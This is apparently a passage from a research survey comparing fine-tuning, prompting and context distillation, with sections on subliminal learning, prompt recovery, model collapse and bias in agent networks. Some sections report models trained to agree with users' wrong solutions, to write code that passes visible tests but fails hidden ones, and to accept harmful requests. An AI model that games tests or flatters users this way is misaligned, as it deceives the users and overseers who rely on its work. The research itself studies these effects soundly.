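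Fine-tuning makes the training text more probable, but it doesn't necessarily make the text's consequences more probable. Lampinen's group therefore had a model read the data in its prompt and write out what followed, for example "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". Fine-tuning on both the original text and these inferences closed most of the gap with putting the data in the prompt, and in several tests it worked better. The weights can evidently store a reversed fact if the training text includes it. In effect, the model generated synthetic data by reasoning before training, whereas a model given the original text in its prompt has to repeat that reasoning for every question.

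A more exploratory test used a procedure instead of facts. The model had to rewrite formulas by invented rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ. Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but more examples changed its results little, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### More of the same kind of text

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages whose strings of symbols follow a random grammar. Incorrect strings were made by adding, deleting or replacing one symbol. A model's score is the chance that it gives a random correct string a higher probability than a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

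The researchers argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair, for instance because one route had more examples or the fine-tuning stopped too soon. They required an exactly defined task that needed no instructions, the same data for both routes, the best settings for each, and a score that meant the same thing for both.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and the gap grew with the number of examples. Every model fine-tuned on 512 strings scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fit in every model's context window, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, prompting scored nearly as high as fine-tuning.

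The researchers then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the same models on the resulting languages. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. But on MNLI, which tests in ordinary English whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning also generalised better to a new kind of text.

These findings are compatible with Lampinen's, because the tasks test different abilities. Recognising another string from the same grammar is very close to what fine-tuning trains. A reversal requires a conclusion that the training text implies but never states. With the changed grammars, nothing in the training strings indicates which rule will change, so a tie there is weak evidence about whether a model can draw inferences from what it has learned.

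The models also differed. Gemini 1.5 Flash was instruction-tuned and could read a whole dataset at once, while Ghosh's models had no instruction tuning and some made poor use of even 32 strings. Both studies found that unfamiliar words hurt prompting. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt route did worst when the artificial language used tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. Neither study gave the two routes equal computation, so they don't show which route works better for the same amount of it.

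With few examples, the strings that were hard for a model after fine-tuning tended to be the same ones that were hard for it with a prompt. This correlation weakened as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning and prompting therefore seem to have similar effects at first and less similar ones as the model learns the language better, whereas one would expect the effects to become more similar if the two were the same process.

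### What a model stores and what it uses

Two students can gain equally from the same data for different reasons. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, split the gain from either route into three parts. They measure it as the number of bits the data save when the model predicts the answer to a new question. Let Q be that answer and Z whatever the model keeps from the data, which is either the saved activations from the prompt or the new weights. P stands for the true probabilities, p for the model's probabilities with the data and p₀ for its probabilities without them. Then

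average gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P(Q)‖p₀(Q)) − average KL(P(Q | Z)‖p(Q | Z))

The first term is the information the model has stored about the answer. The second is the correction of its prior, meaning its expectations before it saw any data. The last is what the model loses by predicting less well than its stored information allows.

Suppose a question has four possible labels, each equally likely to be correct. The original model assigns each label a probability of 1/8 and the remaining 1/2 to words that aren't labels, so its loss on the right answer is 3 bits. Learning which four words are possible would reduce the loss by 1 bit, and knowing the right one would reduce it by 2 more.

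| | Information stored | Correction of the prior | Loss in use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that settles the answer, but the model gives it only 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Fine-tuning that narrows the answer to two labels, each given 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Prompt with random labels, each label given 1/4 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The prompted and fine-tuned models score the same, but better reasoning could improve only the prompted one. The last row shows one possible reason why examples with random labels still help, as Min and colleagues found. These examples show which answers are possible, even though their labels carry no information about the answer to a particular question.

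The formula also limits how much fine-tuning can add. If all the data fit in the prompt, none of their information is lost, so fine-tuning can beat prompting only by as much information as the prompted model fails to use. GPT-2 predicted new passages of Shakespeare better after training on four earlier passages than with those passages in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so it must have left at least that much of the prompt's information unused. Something similar probably explains Ghosh's results with strings that fitted in the prompt. In Lampinen's reversals, the fine-tuned model seems to be the one that failed to use information, since its weights presumably held the link between name and description in a form it could not use to answer the reversed question.

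When the data is too large to fit in the prompt, fine-tuning has an advantage that better use of the prompt cannot remove. Chlon and Huang tested this on a three-layer transformer that had learned to solve regression problems from examples. When the prompt had room for only 16 examples, the gain from prompting stopped growing, and fine-tuning overtook it once there were 256 examples to train on. When every example fitted, prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test block of 16 predictions, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse.

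The split is a form of accounting and doesn't describe how a model learns. Calculating all three terms requires the true probabilities, which can be known for designed problems but not for most real text. Tests on language have so far covered little beyond GPT-2.

### Training that changes how a model reads its prompt

Fine-tuning can also change how well a model uses later prompts. In *Contrast Matters* (Malu et al., 2026), models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that had learned translation by ordinary fine-tuning often did worse than models without this fine-tuning when the prompt contained a close match to the sentence they had to translate.

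One remedy is to include examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, but Malu's group found that random examples taught the models to ignore the prompt, so that even an example nearly identical to the target hardly helped them. When every example closely resembled the target, the models did learn to use the prompt, but they learned less of the task itself and became somewhat more likely to copy an answer that didn't fit. A mixture of related and unrelated examples preserved both abilities. The result of comparing the two routes can therefore depend on how the fine-tuned model learned to treat its prompt.

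### Behaviour that stays with its training prompt

A behaviour trained into the weights can also depend on the prompt. In subliminal learning, some student models showed a preference mainly under the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when this happens with ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They trained each model on each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

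The researchers call a behaviour narrow if it is much more common under the training prompt than under others. They suspected that whether a behaviour is narrow depends on the persona, or character, that the training prompt brings out. To measure a persona before training, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts with a given system prompt and averaged its activations at the last token. They calculated how far this average was from the one for the model's default prompt.

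The further the training prompt was from the default, the less the behaviour spread to other prompts. The average correlation across the four behaviours was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, so even in Qwen distance accounts for only about half of the variation. Zhao's group propose that all of a model's personas share a default one. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes that shared part, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a distant prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

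The team also reset activations in the middle layers to their values before training. This had more effect at the system prompt tokens in models with narrow behaviour, and in models with broad behaviour at the tokens that open every reply, which are the same under all prompts.

Changing the distance gives stronger but uneven evidence. Before training the behaviour, the researchers taught Qwen to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default one, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The gap between the training prompt and the others then shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for agreeing with wrong solutions, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on tests. For goblins it shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3. In a control, similar training on two unrelated personas barely changed the distance but still reduced the gap for agreeing with wrong solutions to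 16.9 points, so some of the reduction must come from the extra training itself.

A developer can also deliberately confine a behaviour largely to one prompt. Qwen models trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When Zhao's group added a forward-KL penalty for changing the model's responses under its default prompt, the rates became 61.0% and 4.5%.

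Instructions in the prompt do not fully cancel training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B accepted none of the harmful requests without a system prompt, and 76.1% of them with a system prompt instructing it to accept. After it was fine-tuned to accept such requests, it accepted all of them without a system prompt, and still accepted 26.2% with a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

### Subliminal data in a prompt

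Number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls are a hard test of the claim that prompts and training work by the same process, because a reader can find little in them. In the original study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues also put such lists in a prompt as examples, and the model did not pick up the teacher's preference. Dubiński and colleagues' prompts also failed, but they contained solved examples of the skill rather than the unrelated text that had carried it to the student, so they are not a second case of this result.

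Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed that the lists do contain information about the animal. In Chlon and Huang's terms, the information is available in the prompt but the model fails to use it. Training has an advantage because thousands of lists change the same weights, some of which also affect the model's answers about animals. Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt acts like a weight change that differs from token to token. The change that helps the model continue a list therefore need not affect its answer to a question about its favourite animal.

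Newer models with longer prompts might pick up more of the signal. A sensitive test would give the prompted model and the student the same lists and measure the probability each assigns to the word "owl" instead of counting sampled answers.

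## Training a model to act as if it had read a prompt

Context distillation combines prompting and training. A teacher model has some text in its prompt, and developers train a student model, often a copy of the teacher, to answer the same way without that text. The student then behaves roughly as if it had read the prompt, and the operator no longer has to process the text with every question.

### Early versions

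Askell and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 for their prompt of 14 invented conversations. At 4,600 words, the prompt took up much of the 8,192 tokens their models could read. They trained the student to reduce

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, p is the student and X is text from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data. This is forward KL, with the prompted original model as the teacher.

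Fine-tuning a model on the prompt itself has a different effect from context distillation. Suppose the prompt C is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With this list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64, though it quickly starts predicting the sequence if consecutive numbers appear. Context distillation trains the student to predict 64 with nothing in its prompt.

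Distilled models produced about as little toxic text as prompted ones. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. Distillation had a much smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt when the models also received a short prompt after training.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions, worked steps and solved examples. The teacher and student could have different prompts, and the student could train on only part of the teacher's output, such as the final answer.

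| What only the teacher had | Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Overlap with reference answers, 10 tasks | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Written-out steps | Correct 8-digit additions | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 solved examples | Correct database queries | 0.3% | 22.1% | 27.7% |
| 8 solved examples | Correct database queries | 0.3% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

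When the model was fine-tuned directly on the same solved examples, only 13.4% of its queries were correct with four examples and 18.9% with eight. Distillation probably did better because the teacher used the examples to answer many new questions, which gave the student much more to train on. The addition result came from a very small model trained only for that task. In an 11-billion-parameter model, accuracy without written steps rose only from 1% to 17%.

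Snell and colleagues also found that the choice of training questions affects what the student learns. They taught a student which task to do when it saw each number, then reassigned the numbers. If each number always came with one kind of text, the student learned to respond to the text instead of the number. It then scored 61% on a task even when the number called for a different one. Mixing the kinds of text reduced this score to 16%.

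### Letting the student write

In these early versions, the student never trained on its own writing. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed this. Their main experiment turns a model's experience into notes and then trains the notes into the weights:

1. The teacher attempts 30 problems and writes general lessons after each one, without learning whether its answer was right.
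2. The researchers join the lessons into notes of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. The student attempts new problems without the notes.
4. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the notes and the student's attempt and gives its probabilities at each position.
5. Training reduces the reverse KL between student and teacher, calculated over the student's 256 most likely tokens.

Training took 50 steps with 128 problems each. The researchers used the same method to train system prompts into the weights for medical questions and for spotting unsafe statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

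| Task and model | No added text | Text in the prompt | Distilled on teacher's text | Distilled on student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The distilled students did better than the prompted model they were imitating. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the students also practised on training problems that the prompted model never saw. But for mathematics and the games, the researchers saved the student every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. This gave the student up to 25 chances to score well. The game test has only 128 levels, so chance can easily change a score by four points.

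Training did little harm to the students' existing abilities. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, the Frozen Lake student scored 67.3% before on-policy training and 67.1% after. The student trained on the teacher's text scored 65.1%.

The researchers also used Qwen3-8B to write notes and teach students with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Putting the 8B model's notes directly in the smaller models' prompts could lower their accuracy, while distillation raised it at both sizes. But the students also learned from a stronger model's probabilities, which might have helped them even without the notes. A control with an 8B teacher that lacked the notes would test this.

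In another test, a 7-billion-parameter teacher with the safety prompt taught a 3-billion-parameter student. The student kept its accuracy on medical questions, which were not part of the training. A student trained on the teacher's own text scored about 4 points lower on those questions.

The teacher's weights need to be fairly stable. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, students reached 53.9% with a fixed teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights.

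### A teacher that sees the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which shows the teacher a different example answer for each question and asks it to respond in its own way. The student sees only the question and writes a response, and training then moves its probabilities for that response toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

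On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with an example answer in its prompt. The prompted model's reasoning was also valid in the 50 responses that Shenfeld and colleagues read. Its KL divergence from the unprompted model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the example answers. They argue that staying closer to the original model helps a student trained to imitate the prompted model keep its earlier abilities.

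The test of new facts used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles, and GPT-5-mini marked the student's responses.

| | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |
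| Fine-tuned on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. When its teacher had both the article and the answer, the SDFT student did almost as well on both kinds of question as the model with the article in its prompt. When the teacher had only the article, the student got all the details right in 75% of cases.

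When one model learned three skills in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost much of each skill when it moved on to the next. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its simplified account of reasoning, self-distillation changes only a small part of what the student has learned, while fine-tuning drives the probability of old solutions towards zero when they conflict with the new task.

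SDFT also helped a model that writes out its reasoning. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its accuracy rose to 43.7% and its responses stayed nearly as long as before.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires a model that can use the example answer. On science questions, it beat fine-tuning by 7 points in a model with 14 billion parameters and by 4 points in one with 7 billion, but did worse than fine-tuning in one with 3 billion. Students sometimes began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although there was no text in their prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped this.

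### Turning a document into a LoRA

These methods require a new round of training for every text. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead train a second network to produce the weight changes. This is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another one. It takes the activations that a document produces in a language model and turns them into a rank-8 LoRA for that model. Training reduces

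KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x))

where c is the document, x is a question and y is the answer the model wrote with the document in its prompt. The model p′ is the same model with the LoRA added and the document removed. Only the hypernetwork's weights change during training.

Most of the about 3.2 million training passages came from educational web pages. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote ten questions about each web passage, and the 2-billion-parameter target model, Gemma-2-2B, answered them with the passage in its prompt. Once trained, the hypernetwork can process a new document in less than a second.

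On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, the model with the LoRA and no document reached 82.5% of the score it got with the document. On three tests with longer documents, it reached about 86%, 53% and 48%. On a sample from SQuAD, ordinary context distillation reached 65% after training on 100 generated questions per passage, compared with 87% for Doc-to-LoRA, and took more than ten minutes per passage. The size of the LoRA may explain part of Doc-to-LoRA's loss, since doubling the rank to 16 raised its SQuAD figure from 81% to 90%.

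The LoRA can also interfere with what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the same questions, so the model had to answer from memory. It scored 0.201 with this sentence in its prompt and 0.096 with a LoRA made from it. Ordinary context distillation caused no such drop. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions about the document, so it may have learned to make LoRAs that cause the model to answer every question as if it were about the document.

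The model that reads the document can also differ from the one that receives the LoRA. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the reader, the 2-billion-parameter model's relative SQuAD score fell from 81% to 71%. But the larger model could also process images. When it read photographs instead of documents, the smaller, text-only model sorted them into ten categories with 75% accuracy, even though the hypernetwork had never trained on images.

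### Can on-policy training teach facts?

SDFT students trained on their own text and learned facts they had not known. This seems to conflict with Tang and Yang's finding that on-policy distillation with reverse KL teaches few facts. Both studies included questions about recent events:

| | Tang and Yang | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the teacher gets the facts | Its weights | An article and answer in its prompt |
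| Direction of KL | Reverse | Reverse in the theory, forward "in practice" |
| Test questions | The same 809 used in training | New questions about the same articles |
| Student's score before training | 11.25% | 0% |
| Student's score after training | 9.64% | 89% |

The direction of KL is the most likely explanation, because switching to forward KL also restored most of the missing facts for Tang and Yang's students. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but say that forward KL worked best in practice. But the SDFT pseudocode uses a reverse-KL gradient, so there is some doubt about which direction produced the 89%.

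The teacher's prompt can affect the student only through the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher that has read an article and one that has memorised it give the same probabilities, the student learns the same thing from both. Putting the article and answer in the prompt may still make the teacher's probabilities easier to learn from, because an SDFT teacher is nearly the same model as its student, and the two should disagree mainly where the facts matter. The lower score without the answer also shows that the prompt makes a difference. But the prompt isn't the whole explanation, because Tang and Yang got very different results from the same teachers by changing only the direction of the KL divergence.

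The tests differ in difficulty too. The entries in Tang and Yang's invented tables are unrelated, while facts about an earthquake are connected and come up in several questions. GPT-5-mini can accept different wordings when it marks answers, but this can't account for a rise from 0% to 89%. Running SDFT on the same articles with each direction of KL divergence would mostly settle the question.

The other two methods fit this explanation. Doc-to-LoRA uses forward KL to teach the contents of documents. Ye and colleagues use reverse KL to teach advice and instructions. Their loss leaves out all but the student's 256 most likely tokens, so it would often fail to teach a fact to which the student gave almost no probability.

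### Subliminal learning as context distillation

The basic owl experiment has the same form as these methods, which is why Hu and colleagues treat it as context distillation:

| | Text only the teacher sees | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Original context distillation | 14 helpful conversations | General text |
| SDFT | An example answer | The question it answers |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | Questions about the document |
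| Owl experiment | An instruction to love owls | Lists of numbers |

Let s* be the teacher's system prompt, s the student's and x a request for more numbers. Over many samples, the loss for fine-tuning on the teacher's lists averages out to

constant + KL(p₀(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

Here p₀ is the original model and p is the student. The formula is essentially the one Askell and colleagues used, with number lists in place of general text. If the student matched the prompted teacher on every input, it would also say that it loved owls. But the training covers only number lists, and many weight changes could fit those, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the preference will transfer.

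Hu and colleagues found that the student's training method can determine whether subliminal learning occurs. Two Llama models showed almost none with the usual LoRA. They did acquire preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing. They also did so when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. Both changes may make it easier for the student to store something that acts like a system prompt. This would fit Nief and colleagues' finding that one student's preference depended mostly on the word "Qwen" in its prompt.

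### Removing the system prompt before training

Training a model on saved answers without the system prompt used to generate them is context distillation, whether or not the developer intends it. Developers often do this, for instance to save tokens or keep the prompt private.

Suppose a pump maker's system prompt tells its assistant to recommend the company's own pumps. When the assistant is about to name a brand, it gives the company's brand a probability of 0.60 with the prompt and 0.10 without it. The developer saves the answers, deletes the system prompt and fine-tunes a copy of the same model on them. The average gradient on the brand's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's:

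0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50

Training therefore strongly raises the brand's score, and the student learns to recommend the company's pumps without the prompt. If the developer had left the system prompt in the training examples, the student would already have given the brand a probability of 0.60, and the average gradient would have been zero, so training would not have moved the instruction into the weights.

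The gradient is zero only if the teacher and student are the same model and the developer keeps every answer. If the developer keeps only the best answers, the student also learns from that selection. Repeated training on a small dataset can also teach it accidental details. If the student is a different model, the gradient isn't zero even if the developer keeps the prompt, but the student can at least learn to link the behaviour to the prompt. The behaviour then spreads to other prompts to varying degrees, as Zhao and Wu's group found with their fine-tuned personas.

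Once the instruction is in the weights, the developer may not be able to cancel it with a new system prompt. Deleting every answer that names the brand could still leave some of the preference in the data, because the prompted model also wrote the remaining answers and they could carry it, as the number lists did. The phrase "Based on the text..." in SDFT students' answers comes from a prompt the students never saw. A developer who wants the answers without the instruction's influence should generate them without the system prompt. To find out what an existing dataset teaches, the developer could train a control student on answers the original model writes to the same questions without the prompt.

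### Recovering a prompt from the data

Deleting a system prompt also doesn't keep it secret. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published SALVE, the search method they had used to recover animal preferences from number lists. They proved that, with unlimited, unfiltered data sampled at normal temperature, the teacher's actual system prompt predicts its answers at least as well as any other prompt, and under mild conditions better than every other.

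Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE searches in stages:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and trains them to predict the dataset. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, so the model puts the vectors into words.
3. It builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts and keeps the four that best predict 256 training examples.
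4. After 12 rounds, it returns the best prompt it has found.

The prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs also worked fairly well in place of the original. One described an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats". When the researchers used the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the animal in 88% of its answers on average, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for Qwen's default. The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the original.

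Seven other search methods never named the animal. One of them found strings that predicted the data almost as well, but they were gibberish. Having the model put the vectors into words seems to matter most, because an earlier method that also did this succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

SALVE also recovered animal preferences from data that had little effect on the Llama students, so it can find a trait that a particular student would not learn. SALVE is therefore useful as an early warning, but it doesn't predict how strongly a given student will change.

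The results were less reliable with preference data chosen to teach flattery or misalignment. The researchers ran the search three times for each of five student models. Another model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change the student's behaviour. For almost all the students, at least one of the three prompts usually led to a correct guess, but a developer who doesn't know the trait in advance would have to decide which of the three to believe. Some prompts also contained invented details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs" in one recovered from the flattery data.

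Hu and colleagues mostly tested datasets they had built to carry a trait. A single prompt may describe only a dataset's strongest effect, and some effects may not fit into a prompt at all, such as the random function that Dubiński and colleagues' student model partly learned from unrelated text. A developer can test a suspicious prompt that SALVE finds by giving it to the model and watching how the model's behaviour changes, but the data could still be unsafe if SALVE finds nothing.

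## Repeated copying and groups of models

In a chain of models, each trains on text from the one before it, so an error or preference can pass through many generations. In a group, models read one another's messages in their prompts, and a developer may later train a model on the record of their conversation.

### What repeated copying loses

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier models. In the simplest case, we start with a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a variance of 1. We draw 100 samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, discard the samples and repeat with the new distribution.

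The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, sets the new mean to the sample average m and the new variance to

v = (1/100) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so v tends to be too small. Its expected value is 99/100 of the variance of the distribution that produced the samples. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

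Most chains keep less variance than this average, because a few that keep much more pull it up. The median chain keeps about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias, but random errors still multiply from round to round, and the median chain ends at about 36%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability one. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation in 100 rounds.

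Rare items are especially likely to be lost. Suppose one pump problem in 1,000 involves a leaking tank, and each generation of models trains on 1,000 problems generated by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no leaks, and a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data could then never produce a leak problem again. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues found two stages of collapse. Errors first build up and the model drifts from the original data, and later the rare events disappear for good. Readers may not notice, since language models can stay fluent while their facts get worse. This pattern motivated *SynthSentry* (2026), a method for detecting synthetic text in training data.

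### When copying does not lead to collapse

The calculation assumes that each round discards all earlier data and that nobody selects among the samples. Suppose instead that every round keeps the old samples, so that the fit in round t uses 100t of them. The expected variance then changes by a factor of

1 − 1/(100t²)

and about 98% remains after 100 rounds, with almost no further loss. Adding real data also works in this example. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95%.

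Language models seem to need more help than this. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data prevents collapse but that small, fixed shares do not, and *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reports a similar condition for loops that keep earlier data. A normal distribution is defined by only two numbers, while a language model has to retain many rare words and facts, most of which a small sample of human text will miss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement may come from terminology, since researchers have used at least eight definitions of model collapse, and a small loss that soon levels off may count under some of them but not others.

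Selection changes the result too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation generated 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those passages to produce the next. Because every model started from the same weights, only the text could carry changes down the chain.

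A score measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped after three generations might have thought the process was working. Keeping the best 70% of the passages sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not. A 13-billion-parameter model judged each passage by testing whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether it survived summarising.

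One explanation comes from a theory of how human languages change. If each learner in a chain combines what it hears with its own prior expectations, those expectations are applied again at every step, and the chain ends up reflecting them instead of the first speaker's data. A good filter counters this by adding information from outside the chain. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, that information came from a larger model, so the result doesn't show that a model could have prevented the drift by judging its own text.

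Zhang, Bai and colleagues' model improved by 13 points after a single round of training on its own unchecked programs. Repeated training on human text can also change a model, so *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias in repeated copying, includes a control that trains repeatedly on the original data alone.

### When reading other models' answers helps

Models in a group pass information to each other through their prompts. In the debates that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, each model first answers alone, then spends several rounds reading the others' answers and reasoning and answering again. The models' weights stay the same. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) instead covers how one agent can retain what another has learned and use it later.

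In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once, and their accuracy rose in 19 of 21 settings, by 7.05% on average. Some models gained more from reflecting on their own answers than from debate. When a third model picked the final answer, it was more accurate than the individual debaters in only about half of the settings.

Exchange between models seems most reliable when the group can recognise a mistake. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) had models turn engineering requirements into formal descriptions. A group that checked and repaired its work raised the share of descriptions with valid syntax from 50% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% for Qwen3-max, over ten attempts each. Whether the group also captured the meaning of the requirements better depended on the model, and it sometimes did slightly worse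 than a single agent.

Groups also take longer to run. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a set of scientific research tasks, the groups that beat a single answer from GPT-5 took 1.85 to 4.5 times as long. A fair test would give the single model the same amount of time. *SMAGDi* (2025) is harder to interpret because it compares a group of Llama models that were only prompted with a single model that was fine-tuned. The group scored 84.2% on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, and the single model scored 77.9%.

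Sometimes the separate agents may not matter much. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gave one model the group's roles as a series of steps, such as decomposing, solving and verifying. This replaced three or four calls with one and kept the group's performance, which suggests that much of the group's gain came from dividing up the work. The method suits groups whose members work one after another, but would not reproduce a debate between agents that answer independently.

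### How bias spreads through a network

Models in a group can pass on errors and prejudices as easily as corrections. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted a bias and tracked it through networks of five agents, all running the same model. The agents made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with "yes" for every man or "no" for every woman, and added an openly sexist justification. They then compared the outcome with a run without the planted bias.

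In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, each agent reads only the previous agent's answer. Among people for whom "yes" was correct, the planted bias changed the gap between how often the system said "yes" for men and for women by up to 0.70. In a fully connected network, where every agent reads all the others' answers and the majority decides, the largest change was 0.25, and that required planting the bias in four of the five agents. In a star, planting the bias in the central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while planting it in one to three outer agents hardly affected the central agent.

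Other agents did not always move towards the planted answer. In chains, Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the bias, and Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions without clearly following the bias. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected reasoning about gender but still reversed their decision, because they dismissed evidence about a woman that they had previously accepted. An auditor who read only the justifications could miss the bias.

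Two other studies found that denser networks made bias worse:

| | Chataigner and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the bias | Planted answers | The agents' own answers | The agents' own answers |
| Measure | Change from a run without the planted answers | Conversations in which no agent ends with a stereotype | How unequally the agents divide probability among three candidates |
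| Effect of dense connections | Less bias | More bias | Often the most bias |

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, asked agents questions whose correct answer was that nobody could know, and whose other answer options were stereotypes. Llama-3.1-70B agents avoided stereotypes in 83.9% of conversations in a chain but only 70.7% in a fully connected network. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 86.9% and 81.8%. Instructions to cooperate, debate or compete had a larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotypes on 86.4% of questions when it answered alone. Groups of four did so in 84.3% of conversations when they cooperated, 77.6% when they debated and 26.7% when they competed. A conversation fails if it contains even one stereotyped answer, so four agents have more chances to fail than one, and the small drop with cooperation may not mean that talking did harm.

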